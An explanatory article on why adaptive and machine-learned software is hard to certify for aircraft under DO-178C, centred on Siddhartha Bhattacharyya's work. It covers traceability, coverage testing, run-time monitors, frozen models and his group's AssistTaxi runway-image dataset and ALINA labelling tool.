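# Siddhartha Bhattacharyya on why learning systems are hard to certify for aircraft

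## How aircraft software is approved, and Bhattacharyya's part in the debate

A regulator has to certify an airliner before it may carry passengers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, or its European counterpart EASA, examines evidence that the aircraft and its systems, including their software, meet the safety rules, and grants or withholds approval. Siddhartha Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at Florida Institute of Technology (Florida Tech), studies software that is hard to certify this way because it learns from data or changes its own behaviour in flight. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a report for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) attribute this difficulty to civil certification's premise that correct behaviour "must be completely specified and verified prior to operation".

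To get aircraft software approved, someone must write down in advance what the system should do in every situation it will meet, and someone must check that it does so before it flies. Engineers can do both for an autopilot they wrote by hand, at some expense. A controller that retunes itself in flight is harder to check in advance, because the software in the air is no longer quite the software that engineers tested. A neural network trained on photographs is hard to specify completely, because nobody wrote down what it should do with each image.

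### What DO-178C asks for

The DO-178C standard puts this premise into practice by setting out the evidence regulators accept for software on civil aircraft. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), manufacturers and their suppliers produce the evidence, evaluators accredited by the aviation authorities check it at four stages of development, and the authorities oversee the evaluators.

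Cofer (2012) explains in *DO-178C*, a set of conference slides, that regulators certify the aircraft, including its "software aspects", rather than software on its own. They accept the DO-178C standard as one means of compliance among possible others, so it does not forbid a learning system. An applicant may propose another route but has to persuade the regulator that it is good enough. In Cofer's sketch of a successful application, the applicant does this by explaining which tool it used, why the tool is acceptable and why a thousand tests are sufficient, and only then, "almost incidentally", gives the test results.

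The evidence a developer must provide depends on what would happen if the software failed. A safety assessment of the whole system assigns each piece of software to one of five levels. Level A is for software whose failure would be catastrophic, which Cofer glosses as "everyone dies". Level B covers hazardous failures with serious injuries, level C failures that significantly reduce safety margins, and level D failures that annoy the crew. Level E is for software whose failure has no effect on safety, such as passenger entertainment. Each higher level adds objectives, which are conditions the developer must show it has met, although Cofer notes that the standard gives no explicit rationale for how it assigns objectives to levels. The levels matter for learning software because the same technique needs much less evidence at level D than at level A. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning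 Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) therefore starts with the lower levels and examines which DO-178C objectives a machine-learning workflow could satisfy.

Suppose, for example, that a fuel system must light an amber warning when the fuel in either wing tank drops below 500 kilograms. To meet the objectives, developers turn this system requirement into high-level software requirements (read both sensors, compare each reading with the threshold, command the light within one second). They then derive an architecture and low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, followed by source code and the object code that the processor runs. At each step, reviewers check the lower item against the upper one and record a link between them. Engineers call this traceability. An auditor can follow the links from the amber warning down to particular lines of code and particular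 tests, or from any line of code back up to the requirement that explains why it is there.

The tests also come from the requirements. In one test, the left tank is set to 499 kilograms and the warning should appear; in another, both tanks are set to 501 and it should not. Robustness tests simulate a dead sensor or an impossible reading. Engineers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure the tests exercised. At level C, every statement must have run at least once. At level B, every decision in the code must also have come out both true and false. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. The decision "left tank low or right tank low" has two conditions and needs only three tests: neither tank low, only the left low, and only the right low.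 A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while trying every combination would take 2<sup>*n*</sup>. For ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

If a block of code never ran under the full set of requirement-based tests, the testers missed a case, the requirements are incomplete, or the block serves no requirement and perhaps should not be on the aircraft. Testers measure coverage with requirement-based tests to find code of this last kind. Cofer describes the purpose of DO-178B, the standard's previous edition, as showing that software "implements requirements and nothing else".

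He also calls DO-178B primarily a quality document, not a safety document. Following it gives good reason to believe that the code meets its requirements, but it is mostly up to the engineers who assess the whole system to judge whether those requirements would keep the aircraft safe. Still, people in the field take the approach's record seriously. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, examined the evidence that DO-178B works and possible explanations of why it does. Among the new difficulties, Rushby was chiefly concerned with the growing interaction between aircraft systems rather than with learning.

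DO-178C replaced the 1992 edition in 2011. The committee that wrote it had instructions to change the core text as little as possible and to cover newer technologies in separate supplements. By Cofer's account, the new documents covered qualifying software tools, model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (mathematical proof about software). None addressed software that learns. The 2015 report therefore measured adaptive systems against a standard with central ideas from 1992.

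### Adaptive, learned and frozen components

An adaptive system is software that changes how it responds while it is operating. NASA's research centre at Edwards, California, flew an example: a heavily modified F-15 fighter with an extra processor that ran neural-network algorithms for flight control. Airliners have long used a more limited method called gain scheduling, in which engineers work out control settings beforehand for different flight conditions and the software selects among them during flight. Because every setting exists before approval, engineers can test them all. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, called gain scheduling a partial form of adaptive control. He wrote that truly adaptive controllers, which use learning algorithms and re-estimate the aircraft's behaviour in flight, had not yet been deployed commercially after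 about five decades of research, and he attributed this to the certification process.

A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data or experience, not from rules that somebody wrote. ExpertFile's *NASA Grant Funds Research Exploring Methods of Training Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes an example from Bhattacharyya's laboratory. He and his doctoral students went up in a Piper Archer at sunrise to photograph the view, including the glare, for models that pick out the painted lines on runways and taxiways. Such a model can need more than 100,000 images. After training, it may find the centreline very well, but it contains no written rule for "centreline in glare" that a reviewer could read.

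A frozen component is a learned component that no longer changes once the regulator has approved it. In a research poster, *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues outline a design that works roughly this way. They coded pilots' checklists as a graph and let a software agent learn the best path through it offline. The agent in operation would use the new rules only after engineers had verified them.

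The categories overlap and are often confused. "Learned" describes where software's behaviour came from, while "adaptive" describes whether it is still changing. The taxiway model is learned in either case, but it is frozen if engineers fix its internal numbers before delivery and adaptive if it keeps adjusting them after every landing. Regulators care about the difference. Slides from the FAA (2024) suggest that repeatable testing may be possible only for "locked" (frozen) techniques. An argument that holds against adaptive software may therefore not apply to frozen software.

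All of these examples come from research. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw reported in their 2024 review, *ML meets aerospace*, that commercial aircraft contained no AI components at the time, even in their entertainment systems.

### Bhattacharyya's work since 2013

Bhattacharyya came to the subject from formal methods. According to his Florida Tech profile, he was a senior research engineer from 2013 to 2016 at Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer now part of Collins Aerospace. The NASA report dates from those years. At Florida Tech he runs a laboratory called ASSIST (Assured Safety, Security, and Intent with Systematic Tactics), which develops ways to assure the performance of intelligent systems.

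NASA has paid for much of what followed. From February 2020 to December 2023 it funded a project on assuring the interaction between people and "increasingly autonomous systems", Bhattacharyya and colleagues' term for aircraft systems that take over more functions than current ones do. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues built a software copilot for an air taxi and checked it by formal proof. A one-year grant from July 2024 paid for the work on runway and taxiway images. The current project, TRANSCEND, began in August 2025 and runs to 2028. Bhattacharyya leads its engineering side, and Meredith Carroll, a professor of aviation human factors, leads the human side.

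These projects moved from control algorithms to a rule-based copilot to models trained on photographs, but the certification problem remains. According to Florida Tech's *NASA Asks Researchers to Help Define Trustworthiness in Autonomous Systems*, the hoped-for result of TRANSCEND is groundwork for a future process of certifying learning-enabled systems. Bhattacharyya, the lead author of the NASA report, was therefore still working towards such a process ten years after that report.

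### Who wrote the 2015 report

NASA's Langley Research Center commissioned *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* and published it in March 2015 as a contractor report. Bhattacharyya and Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins wrote it with David Musliner, Joseph Mueller and Eric Engstrom of Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT) in Minneapolis. They surveyed the adaptive and intelligent algorithms that civil aviation might use, sorted them by approach, and identified the gaps and challenges in certifying each approach. The survey covered both piloted and unmanned aircraft, and included artificial intelligence as well as adaptive control.

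The same five people presented a ten-page version that June at the International Conference on Unmanned Aircraft Systems (ICUAS) in Denver. They kept the title, *Certification considerations for adaptive systems*, but narrowed the subject to unmanned aircraft (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015). They also offered strategies that "may make it possible" to overcome the challenges of certifying adaptive software.

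NASA's catalogue entry lists the five as joint authors, Bhattacharyya first, and does not attribute any part of the text to a particular author. One of the five, Cofer, had served on the committee that produced DO-178C and had helped to develop its supplement on formal methods, according to AIAA's *Darren Cofer*. The argument that DO-178C fits adaptive software poorly is therefore hard to dismiss as an outsider's misreading.

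The reasoning about certification in the 2015 report is better credited to its five authors together than to Bhattacharyya alone. He led the study and put his name to its conclusions, and he has expressed a similar view elsewhere. In the abstract for a talk, *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, he and colleagues from Florida Tech and Rockwell Collins wrote that current ways of designing adaptive agents "fail to assure correctness of the adapted components". This is good evidence that he holds the view, but not that he thought of it first.

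Jacklin had made a similar complaint seven years before Bhattacharyya and four co-authors did. Another NASA-sponsored study, *Final Report - Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, traced the problem to an "underlying assumption of non-adaptive software" behind the standard's requirement-based tests. In 2025, *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* still found that DO-178C lacks the adaptability that data-driven systems need.

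Bhattacharyya's own views are harder to establish because the public record is limited and consists mostly of joint papers. The developers of Soar, the rule-based framework in which he and his colleagues build their agents, list eight of his papers from between 2015 and 2026, all with co-authors (Soar's *Publications*). Jennifer Davis, who led the air-taxi project's work at Collins Aerospace, gave the project's talk at one conference (Davis, in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*). There seems to be no long interview or recorded lecture in which Bhattacharyya sets out the certification argument himself.

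University news stories include a few short quotations from Bhattacharyya. Discussing TRANSCEND, he asks how engineers can carry their assumptions from design into operation, so that people can trust learning systems and "know when they're going to fail". Discussing the taxiway models, he says he wants a system that alerts its user when it is not confident in a decision. Both remarks are about warning people in time, and neither mentions DO-178C, traceability or coverage, so the only sources for his position on those topics are texts he co-wrote.

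## Software whose behaviour changes after approval

Rushby's objection to adaptive flight control, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, is that it is not "a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm". This covers two problems that people often confuse, though a program can have either one alone. If the algorithm is not fixed, the software in use may differ from what engineers tested before approval. If the implementation is not deterministic, the software may fail to repeat its tested behaviour even if it has not changed.

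*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which Bhattacharyya co-wrote, refers to the "adaptive and non-deterministic behaviors" of such systems. It cites *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) for this point rather than arguing for it. Rushby co-wrote that earlier paper, a NASA-funded study of cockpits with fewer pilots.

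The 2015 report's premise that a system is completely specified before it operates is most relevant to the first objection. Adaptive systems conflict with this premise because their designers deliberately leave some behaviours for the software to learn or tune in flight, as Rushby (2009) explains in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*.

### The same code, a different response

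A toy controller, made up here as an illustration, shows how this can happen without anyone touching the code. Let *x* be the aircraft's error, meaning how far it has strayed from the attitude the pilot wants, and let a prime mark a rate of change:

*x*′ = *ax* + *u*, *u* = −*kx*, *k*′ = *x*²

The number *a* describes the aircraft. If *a* is positive, the error grows unless it is corrected. The control *u* counteracts the error with a strength *k*, called the gain. The third equation makes the controller adaptive, because the gain rises as long as there is any error.

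Putting the second equation into the first gives *x*′ = (*a* − *k*)*x*, so the error grows while *k* is below *a* and shrinks once *k* is above it. The sum *x*² + (*k* − *a*)² also stays constant during a run, so the gain settles at *a* plus the square root of that constant when *x* reaches zero.

With *a* = 1, and starting from *k* = 0 and *x* = 1, the constant is 2 and the gain settles at 1 + √2, about 2.41. The error grows to 1.41 before it dies out. If the gain is kept and a second gust sets *x* to 1 again, the constant is 3, the gain settles at 1 + √3, about 2.73, and the error shrinks from the start. The same code responds differently to the same gust. After *n* such gusts the gain is 1 + √(*n* + 1), which has no upper limit, and a real aircraft with slow actuators would eventually begin to oscillate. A tester who recorded only the first gust would see neither the changed response nor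 the oscillation.

### Jacklin's reply on repeatability

Nothing in the example is random, so setting *k* back to 0 and *x* to 1 reproduces the first response exactly. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification of Learning*, answers the charge of nondeterminism by arguing that an adaptive system built from mathematical algorithms should behave predictably given the same initial conditions and history of inputs. He considers most controllers deterministic and attributes the nondeterminism to the environment. He thinks it only partly reasonable to hold the environment's nondeterminism against the software, since engineers build adaptive controllers precisely to handle damage and other conditions that nobody foresaw.

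He grants one concern, that a controller may have to restart in flight. If a power interruption reset the toy controller's gain to zero, the next gust would produce the large swing again, perhaps long after the crew had grown used to the small one. Saving the gain would avoid that, but engineers would then have to show that the saved value still suited the aircraft.

Two years later, Jacklin wrote less carefully that adaptive flight controls have "high degrees of non-linearity and non-determinism". His earlier position looks right if "non-determinism" is used strictly, at least for controllers of this kind. The objection is stronger against software that draws random numbers while it explores, or that runs on parallel processors whose timing varies, though engineers can often design out both sources of variation.

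Vertical's opinion piece *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* makes a stronger claim, that nobody can certify a system with unpredictable outputs because current standards require verification of every output. This argument would also rule out certifying conventional software, because requirement-based tests only sample its outputs too.

Determinism lets investigators replay a recorded flight exactly, but testers still cannot predict what the controller will have learned by its thousandth flight, because they do not have the inputs it will have received by then. Jacklin's reply therefore answers most of the second objection but does not address the first.

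### Whether proof or testing can cover the changes

One way to meet the first objection is to prove something that holds whatever the software learns. For a controller that adapts all the time, Rushby suggests proving it safe for any values of the learned parameters, so that learning affects performance but not safety. The toy controller has a weaker property of this kind. Since *x*² + (*k* − *a*)² stays constant, the error eventually dies out for every starting gain and every fixed *a*. Engineers could prove this before approval, and the proof would still apply after a thousand gusts.

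But it applies only to an aircraft that obeys the equation. Jacklin found the same weakness in Lyapunov proofs, the stability proofs that control engineers normally use. These need a model of the aircraft in every flight condition of interest, and if damage changes the model, the proof no longer establishes stability. Even when the model is right, the proof does not establish how fast the controller learns, and a controller that learns too slowly may be useless. Gain margin and phase margin, the usual measures of how far a system is from instability, also mean little when the controller keeps changing.

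Simulating every combination of ten parameters at five values each takes 9,765,625 runs, and Jacklin expected a full search of this sort to be intractable.

Some developers argued that they could satisfy every DO-178B guideline for an adaptive controller with their existing methods. Jacklin sorted the guidelines into 25 topics and marked only six as harder for adaptive systems, including defining the requirements and choosing the test cases. He accepted that a developer could write the documents for those six, but the standard gave no measure of whether the documents were good enough, and no certified adaptive controller existed for comparison.

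Jacklin thought the solution was either to require less of the adaptive controller or to put it into service with tools that check it continuously. NASA had tried an early tool of this kind on its research F-15. The tool estimated how well the neural network was performing at each moment from the spread of the network's internal values, without needing to know what those values should have been.

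### Run-time monitors

Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not name their mitigation strategies in the abstract of their 2015 conference paper. Rushby and Cofer describe one strategy, the run-time monitor, in detail. Run-time monitors now have an industry standard, ASTM International's *ASTM F3269-21* (2021).

Engineers can run a simpler, trusted program, called a monitor, beside the complex one to check a few limits, rather than try to show that the complex program always behaves well. The complex program controls the system while it stays within those limits. If the system reaches one, the monitor switches control to a fallback that engineers can certify in the ordinary way. Rushby compares the limit to a guardrail and traces the design to the computer scientist Lui Sha, who called it the Simplex architecture.

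*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) applied the idea to taxiing. A neural network estimated the centreline's position from camera images and guided the steering. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline by other means. The preferred one used GPS velocity. The second found the painted line with conventional image processing. It was used when GPS was missing or less accurate, and could also correct the GPS estimate. The third used measured accelerations when the other two were unavailable.

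At each moment, a selector picked the monitor with the most trustworthy estimate, and a contingency manager issued one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The slow command shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often than it would with the halt command alone. Another monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, and its result could end a temporary slow or halt command.

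Cofer's team then deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and tested it taxiing at four in the afternoon, then trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. Both times the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. According to Assured Autonomy, a website for the research programme, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and a simulated defect.

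The planted fault was bad training, not learning during operation, but monitors that check the aircraft's position work the same way whatever caused the steering error. They could catch a controller that had drifted since approval just as well as one that was poor from the start. According to Cofer's slides, a goal of the standard is to let developers keep changing an unmanned aircraft's complex function without recertifying the vehicle, if the FAA accepts the monitors and the architecture.

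Cofer also asks whether engineers can define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network itself. Taxiing is a relatively easy case because there are several independent ways to locate the aircraft and stopping is usually safe, whereas an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

### When the aircraft is damaged

Engineers set a monitor's limits and design its fallback using a model of the intact aircraft. If the aircraft loses part of a wing, the monitor may allow a dangerous manoeuvre or block the one that would save the aircraft. Coping with such damage is one of the main reasons for wanting adaptive control.

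Rushby thinks it is almost impossible to write down useful assumptions about damage. Even the assumption that an aircraft has lost part of a control surface leaves open whether the piece came off cleanly or is still flapping. He concludes that engineers may as well assume an undamaged aircraft, but then a pilot or an automatic system has to remove the guardrail when that assumption fails. He considers an automatic switchover impossible to certify and expects that pilots would never use a manual one.

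Rushby gives an example of automatic detection going wrong. In May 1997 the crew of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a violent upset. The aircraft's systems classed a roll rate of more than 40 degrees a second as implausible and reset the flight displays. The roll was real, and the reset left the pilots without instruments they needed for the recovery.

He also bounds the risk of a monitor that switches an aircraft into adaptive mode. The part of the bound that covers false alarms is

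(1 − *f*) × *c* × *P*

where *f* is the share of flights that need the adaptive mode, *c* is the cost of entering it wrongly, and *P* is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in a way that allows false alarms. Hardly any flights need the mode, so 1 − *f* is close to one. The cost is presumably large. *P* therefore has to be very small indeed, and Rushby expects the likeliest flaw to be one that careful coding cannot fix, namely a monitor that correctly checks the wrong property.

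Despite his objection, Rushby finds monitors attractive for trimming an aircraft more efficiently and for reducing the number of precalculated control settings, which can run to 30 sets, each needing certification. Crude classical controllers would provide the safeguard, and they would only have to be safe, even if they performed poorly. To deal with damage, he would rather have a better aeroplane. Advocates of adaptive control often cite the DC-10 that lost its hydraulics and crashed at Sioux City, but Rushby answers that the remedy there was a sounder design. He also cites the fatal crash of an X-15 rocket plane, which he blames on adaptive control.

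### A pilot's licence for software

Bhattacharyya's Florida Tech profile lists an October 2016 patent for a different idea, "Verifiable autonomy: A step towards pilot's license for autonomy", with Jennifer Davis and two others. Trea's *Angus L. M. T. McLean*, which lists one co-inventor's patents, includes a Rockwell Collins patent in Bhattacharyya's name from December 2016, "Autonomous aircraft operating system, device, and method". These are probably the same patent, although the titles and months differ.

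Neither title specifies what an examiner would test, so the content of such a licence is a matter of inference. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland dissertation, contrasts how the US Navy approves aircraft and pilots. The Navy clears an aircraft through engineering analysis of its risks, but qualifies a pilot through what is "largely a trust process", in which a commanding officer comes to trust the pilot's decisions when things go wrong. An examiner would presumably assess software much as the Navy assesses pilots, by putting it through a selection of flights, including failures and surprises, and judging its decisions. The checklist poster by Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggests some things to check, such as whether a software pilot starts its checklist promptly and covers every item.

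Specifying a system fully in advance means writing down a response for every situation, whereas an examiner only has to recognise a good response in the situations chosen for the test. A licence can also expire, so software that has kept learning could be examined again. Tate, Grier and colleagues assessed licensing for the Department of Defense in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), reasoning that comprehensive testing is impractical or impossible when a system's response to the same inputs can change over time.

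The weak point of licensing a neural network like a pilot is that a sample of flights provides limited evidence. Examiners know enough about people to assume that a pilot who handles an engine failure calmly will not mistake a shadow for a runway. They have no such background knowledge of a neural network. Jacklin notes that certification authorities often want failure rates below one in a billion. If that means per flight hour, showing it by flying alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years, and the software could not change in that time. A licence looks more plausible for functions whose failure does little harm, or for those with a pilot or a monitor as backup.

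### Freezing the component before approval

The simplest response is to stop the learning before certification. Vertical reports that most developers who use machine learning for autonomy intend to freeze a version that meets its requirements, test it "relentlessly" and submit it to the regulator. The Air Current notes in its glossary that a frozen model on suitable hardware may be deterministic, and that the first aviation certification efforts focus on such models. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* covers only non-adaptive systems, and finds that standard methods can meet every applicable objective at level D. It leaves learning during operation for later work.

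Freezing a model that finds taxiway lines loses little, because learning was needed only to build it. Freezing a flight controller can remove the whole benefit of learning. Suppose engineers freeze the toy controller's gain at 2.41. Every gust of the same size now produces the same response, and the tests stay valid. If damage then raises *a* from 1 to 3, the gain is too low and the error grows without limit. A controller that could still adapt would have raised its gain to about 4.16 after a gust of the same size and recovered.

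Ganeriwala and colleagues allow only limited learning in a system that warns pilots about unreliable position sensors. The system always warns when the sensors' disagreement reaches a set safety range, and never warns when it is in the normal range. It learns whether the pilot wants a warning only for two levels in between. Engineers can verify the fixed parts in advance, and what the software learns cannot override them.

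Freezing a network fully resolves the objection that software may change after its tests, and on suitable hardware it resolves most of the objection about nondeterminism. It does not help when the aircraft or its surroundings change, and each retrained version needs new evidence. Other objections remain because they do not depend on change. A frozen network still contains no written rule that a reviewer could trace to a requirement, and tests that run every line of its code may reveal little about what it learned.

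## Tracing requirements, measuring test coverage and relying on training data

A neural network that finds taxiway lines consists of a short program that multiplies and adds, and a long list of numbers, called weights, set during training. A reviewer can read the program, but nothing in it concerns taxiways, and with other weights it could sort photographs of cats. Engineers at the autonomous-flight company Xwing therefore consider the weights at least as important as the code that processes them (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, 2023).

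The weights do not correspond to requirements one by one either. In the fuel warning, the number 500 appears in both the requirement and the code, so an auditor can link the two. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together to reduce its total error over all the training images, and each weight usually plays some part in handling many of those images. Most of the weights probably help keep the aircraft on the line in glare, so an auditor could not trace that behavior to a few of them.

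The abstracts of the 2015 report and conference paper by Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention neither traceability nor structural coverage. Darren Cofer, one of Bhattacharyya's four co-authors, later argued in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that the traceability objectives are "irrelevant" to neural networks, because no neuron, weight or line of code represents a design choice that engineers could trace to a particular requirement. Bhattacharyya may well agree, but this version of the argument is Cofer's.

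Conventional avionics also keep some of their behaviour in data files, and DO-178C already has objectives for showing that such a file is correct and complete. A reviewer can check a fuel threshold in the file against the requirement it came from. A developer could perhaps submit a network's weights as another data file, but the reviewer would have no independent way of knowing what any individual weight should be. The only practical check is to run the network and examine its outputs.

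### Full coverage of a network's code

Suppose an alarm must sound if an aircraft is low (A) and its wheels are up (B). For the hand-written decision "A and B", modified condition/decision coverage requires three tests: both true, only A true, and only B true. The alarm should sound only in the first test. If the programmer had typed "or" by mistake, the alarm would sound in all three, and the tester would notice.

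A single artificial neuron can do the same job. Count true as 1 and false as 0, and sound the alarm if *s* is above zero, where

*s* = *A* + *B* − 1.5

The code now has one decision with one condition, "*s* is above zero", so two tests are enough for full coverage. The alarm sounds when both inputs are true, because *s* is 0.5, and does not sound when both are false, because *s* is −1.5.

Now suppose training had produced −0.5 instead of −1.5. The neuron would compute "A or B", and the alarm would go off on every normal landing. Yet the same two tests would still pass and give full coverage. A tester working from the requirement would probably think of the missing case here, but nobody can list all the cases for camera images. Coverage measurement is supposed to catch the cases that testers forget.

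Full coverage is no harder to reach in a large network than in a small one, because thousands of neurons usually share the same few lines of code. If the programmer writes the usual activation step as "take the larger of *s* and zero", it contains no decision, and processing one image runs every line whatever the weights are. If the programmer writes it as "if *s* is above zero", the tests need one neuron with a positive sum and one with a negative sum, and a single image will nearly always supply both. Cofer complains that 100% coverage is too easy to reach with a neural network and cannot detect unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data.

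Counting neurons instead of lines of code does not help testers much. A small network with three layers of 50 neurons, each either on or off, allows up to 2<sup>150</sup> patterns, or about 10<sup>45</sup>. Nobody can test them all, and switching each neuron on and off once is again too easy a standard.

### Wilkinson's diagnosis

Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj (2013) place the main difficulty earlier in development, before anyone writes code. The abstract of their report for NASA, *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, describes the problem as "principally one of developing correct and complete high level requirements", together with constraints on the system.

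Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) developed this view for the FAA in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*. Using an adaptive flight controller as their example, they went through the DO-178C objectives and noted which might be harder to meet and why. A few, such as following coding standards, did not seem harder. Traceability was harder because reviewers could not easily confirm that the links covered everything the software might learn to do, or that the software would do nothing else. Structural coverage was insufficient because it did not measure how many of the possible learned states the tests had reached.

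Their remedy begins with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. Engineers use it to derive the properties the controller must have. For example, the controller must remain stable, each learned parameter must stay within a known range, and a fallback must take over if a parameter leaves its range. Engineers then show, more by mathematical analysis than by testing, that the software has these properties. Wilkinson and colleagues thought this would need no major change to the regulatory framework.

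If they are right, the lack of a link between weights and requirements matters less. Engineers could trace a requirement to a property of the whole component and prove that property, without finding the line of code responsible. Regulators could keep DO-178C and put more effort into examining requirements.

Work on collision avoidance at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) suggests that this can succeed when the requirements are complete. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, start from a table that gives the correct advice for every point on a grid of encounters between two aircraft. Full-scale tables of this kind are too big for the memory of current avionics, so the researchers train a network to reproduce the table in compressed form. They then compare the network with the table at every grid point and store corrections for its mistakes in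 a smaller table, which overrides the network. In their best designs the network alone gets at least 97% of the entries right, and the combined system gets all of them right. Nobody needs to interpret the network's weights, because the tests cover every input in the specification. Encounters between grid points need a separate argument.

Taxiway images have no such table. A requirement to "find the centreline" is easy to write, but nobody can list the right answer for every possible picture. The diagnosis therefore fits control laws and collision tables better than it fits vision. Wilkinson and colleagues also acknowledged that they lacked a way to sort learned states into a manageable number of equivalent groups and a measure of how many of those states the tests had covered. Without these, a tester would not know when to stop, even with good requirements.

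The disagreement with Cofer is mostly about emphasis, since the first challenge on his list is whether the requirements are complete. In a vision system, the training images have to stand in for detailed requirements that nobody could write, so the safety argument depends partly on the quality of those images. Bhattacharyya's group has worked on this problem.

### AssistTaxi

In *AssistTaxi*, Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) describe a collection of more than 300,000 images of runways and taxiways. They mounted three cameras in the cockpit of a Piper Warrior, a small single-engine aircraft, and filmed taxiing, take-offs and landings at two Florida airports, Melbourne Orlando International and Valkaria. The images come from 15 daytime videos recorded on 19 May 2022 and 19 February 2023. The group put about a fifth of its recordings online and offered to share more on request.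 Earlier researchers had used flight simulators or proprietary data to test their safety methods for taxiing, and the group knew of no public collection of real images.

Ganeriwala and colleagues acknowledge that the collection lacks diversity, because it consists of clear-sky daylight scenes. The number of images also overstates its variety, since neighbouring video frames are almost identical. The group later labelled 60,249 frames from three videos totalling about 16 minutes, or roughly 60 frames a second. At that rate, the whole collection is about an hour and a half of video.

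### How ALINA labels the images

Before a network can learn from these frames, someone has to mark where the line is in each one. The group's first method required a person to outline the area around the line again whenever the scene changed. Khan, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *ALINA*, automated more of the work. ALINA, short for Advanced Line Identification and Notation Algorithm, is hand-written image processing, so a reviewer can read its rules. It works as follows:

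1. A user marks the corners of a trapezoid on a video's first frame, where the taxiway line should appear. ALINA uses the same trapezoid for every later frame.
2. ALINA stretches the trapezoid into a rectangle, as if the camera were looking straight down.
3. It converts each pixel's colour into hue, saturation and brightness, and rescales each of these to run from 0 to 255, which reduces the effect of changing light.
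4. It turns a pixel white if its saturation is at least 70 and its brightness at least 170, and black otherwise. Any hue is acceptable.
5. It counts the white pixels in each column. If no column has at least 150, it records that the frame contains no line. Otherwise it finds the centre of the line.
6. From that point, a search procedure called CIRCLEDAT collects the pixels that belong to the line. It keeps a list of pixels to visit. When it reaches a white one, it records it and adds every unvisited pixel within a fixed distance to the list. It stops when the list is empty.
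7. ALINA converts the result back to the original view, colours the line red and saves the coordinates of its pixels.

CIRCLEDAT can therefore cross small gaps in worn paint but leaves out white patches too far from the line. Khan and colleagues chose the 150-pixel threshold by experiment. With no threshold, 83% of detections in their comparison were false positives. A threshold of 75 pixels reduced this to 22%, and 150 reduced it to zero.

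ALINA took about 50 milliseconds per frame, so 60,249 frames would take about 50 minutes. The user drew three trapezoids, one per video, while the older method would have needed 120 outlines.

To check the labels, Khan and colleagues picked 120 frames in which the scene changed. They outlined the lines by hand and used a standard edge-detection program to produce reference pixels. ALINA's recall, the share of these pixels it found, was 98.45%, compared with 91.14% for the older method. Recall does not count pixels wrongly marked as line, so a program that marked the entire image would score 100%.

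They justify the sample of 120 with the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem. In the form they use, these theorems apply to independent random samples. They chose the frames by hand, so the theorems do not provide a margin of error for the other 60,129 frames. Frames in which the scene changes may be harder than average, in which case ALINA could be better than its score.

### Runways and taxiways

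Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tried to extend ALINA to runways in *Runway vs. Taxiway* and found that it worked much less well there. Taxiway lines are typically yellow, while runway markings are mostly white, which has so little saturation that ALINA's original colour rule would tend to reject it. The team adjusted the colour thresholds and the search area, with limited improvement. ALINA often labelled the horizon or other background as a marking. It also missed parts of lines, sometimes because the propeller was in the way, and in one example it labelled only the right-hand line of a pair.

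Ganeriwala and colleagues proposed sorting the images first. A neural network called AssistNet would classify each frame as showing a taxiway or a runway. ALINA would then label the taxiway frames, and a separate algorithm that the team had yet to develop would label the runway frames.

They began with 250 images of each kind, and AssistNet often confused the two because the surrounding surfaces looked alike. They then added more images, cropped out the horizon and raised the resolution. They split the labelled images 70:20:10 into training, validation and test sets, and AssistNet reached 99.5% accuracy on the validation set. It still confused some faded or partly hidden taxiway markings.

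The 99.5% figure is probably optimistic for new images. The team used validation results to guide its changes to the data and the network, so the validation set was no longer a fresh test. The validation images may also include near-copies of training images, unless the team kept all the images from each video in the same set. A more convincing test would use images from an airport that was not in AssistNet's training or validation data.

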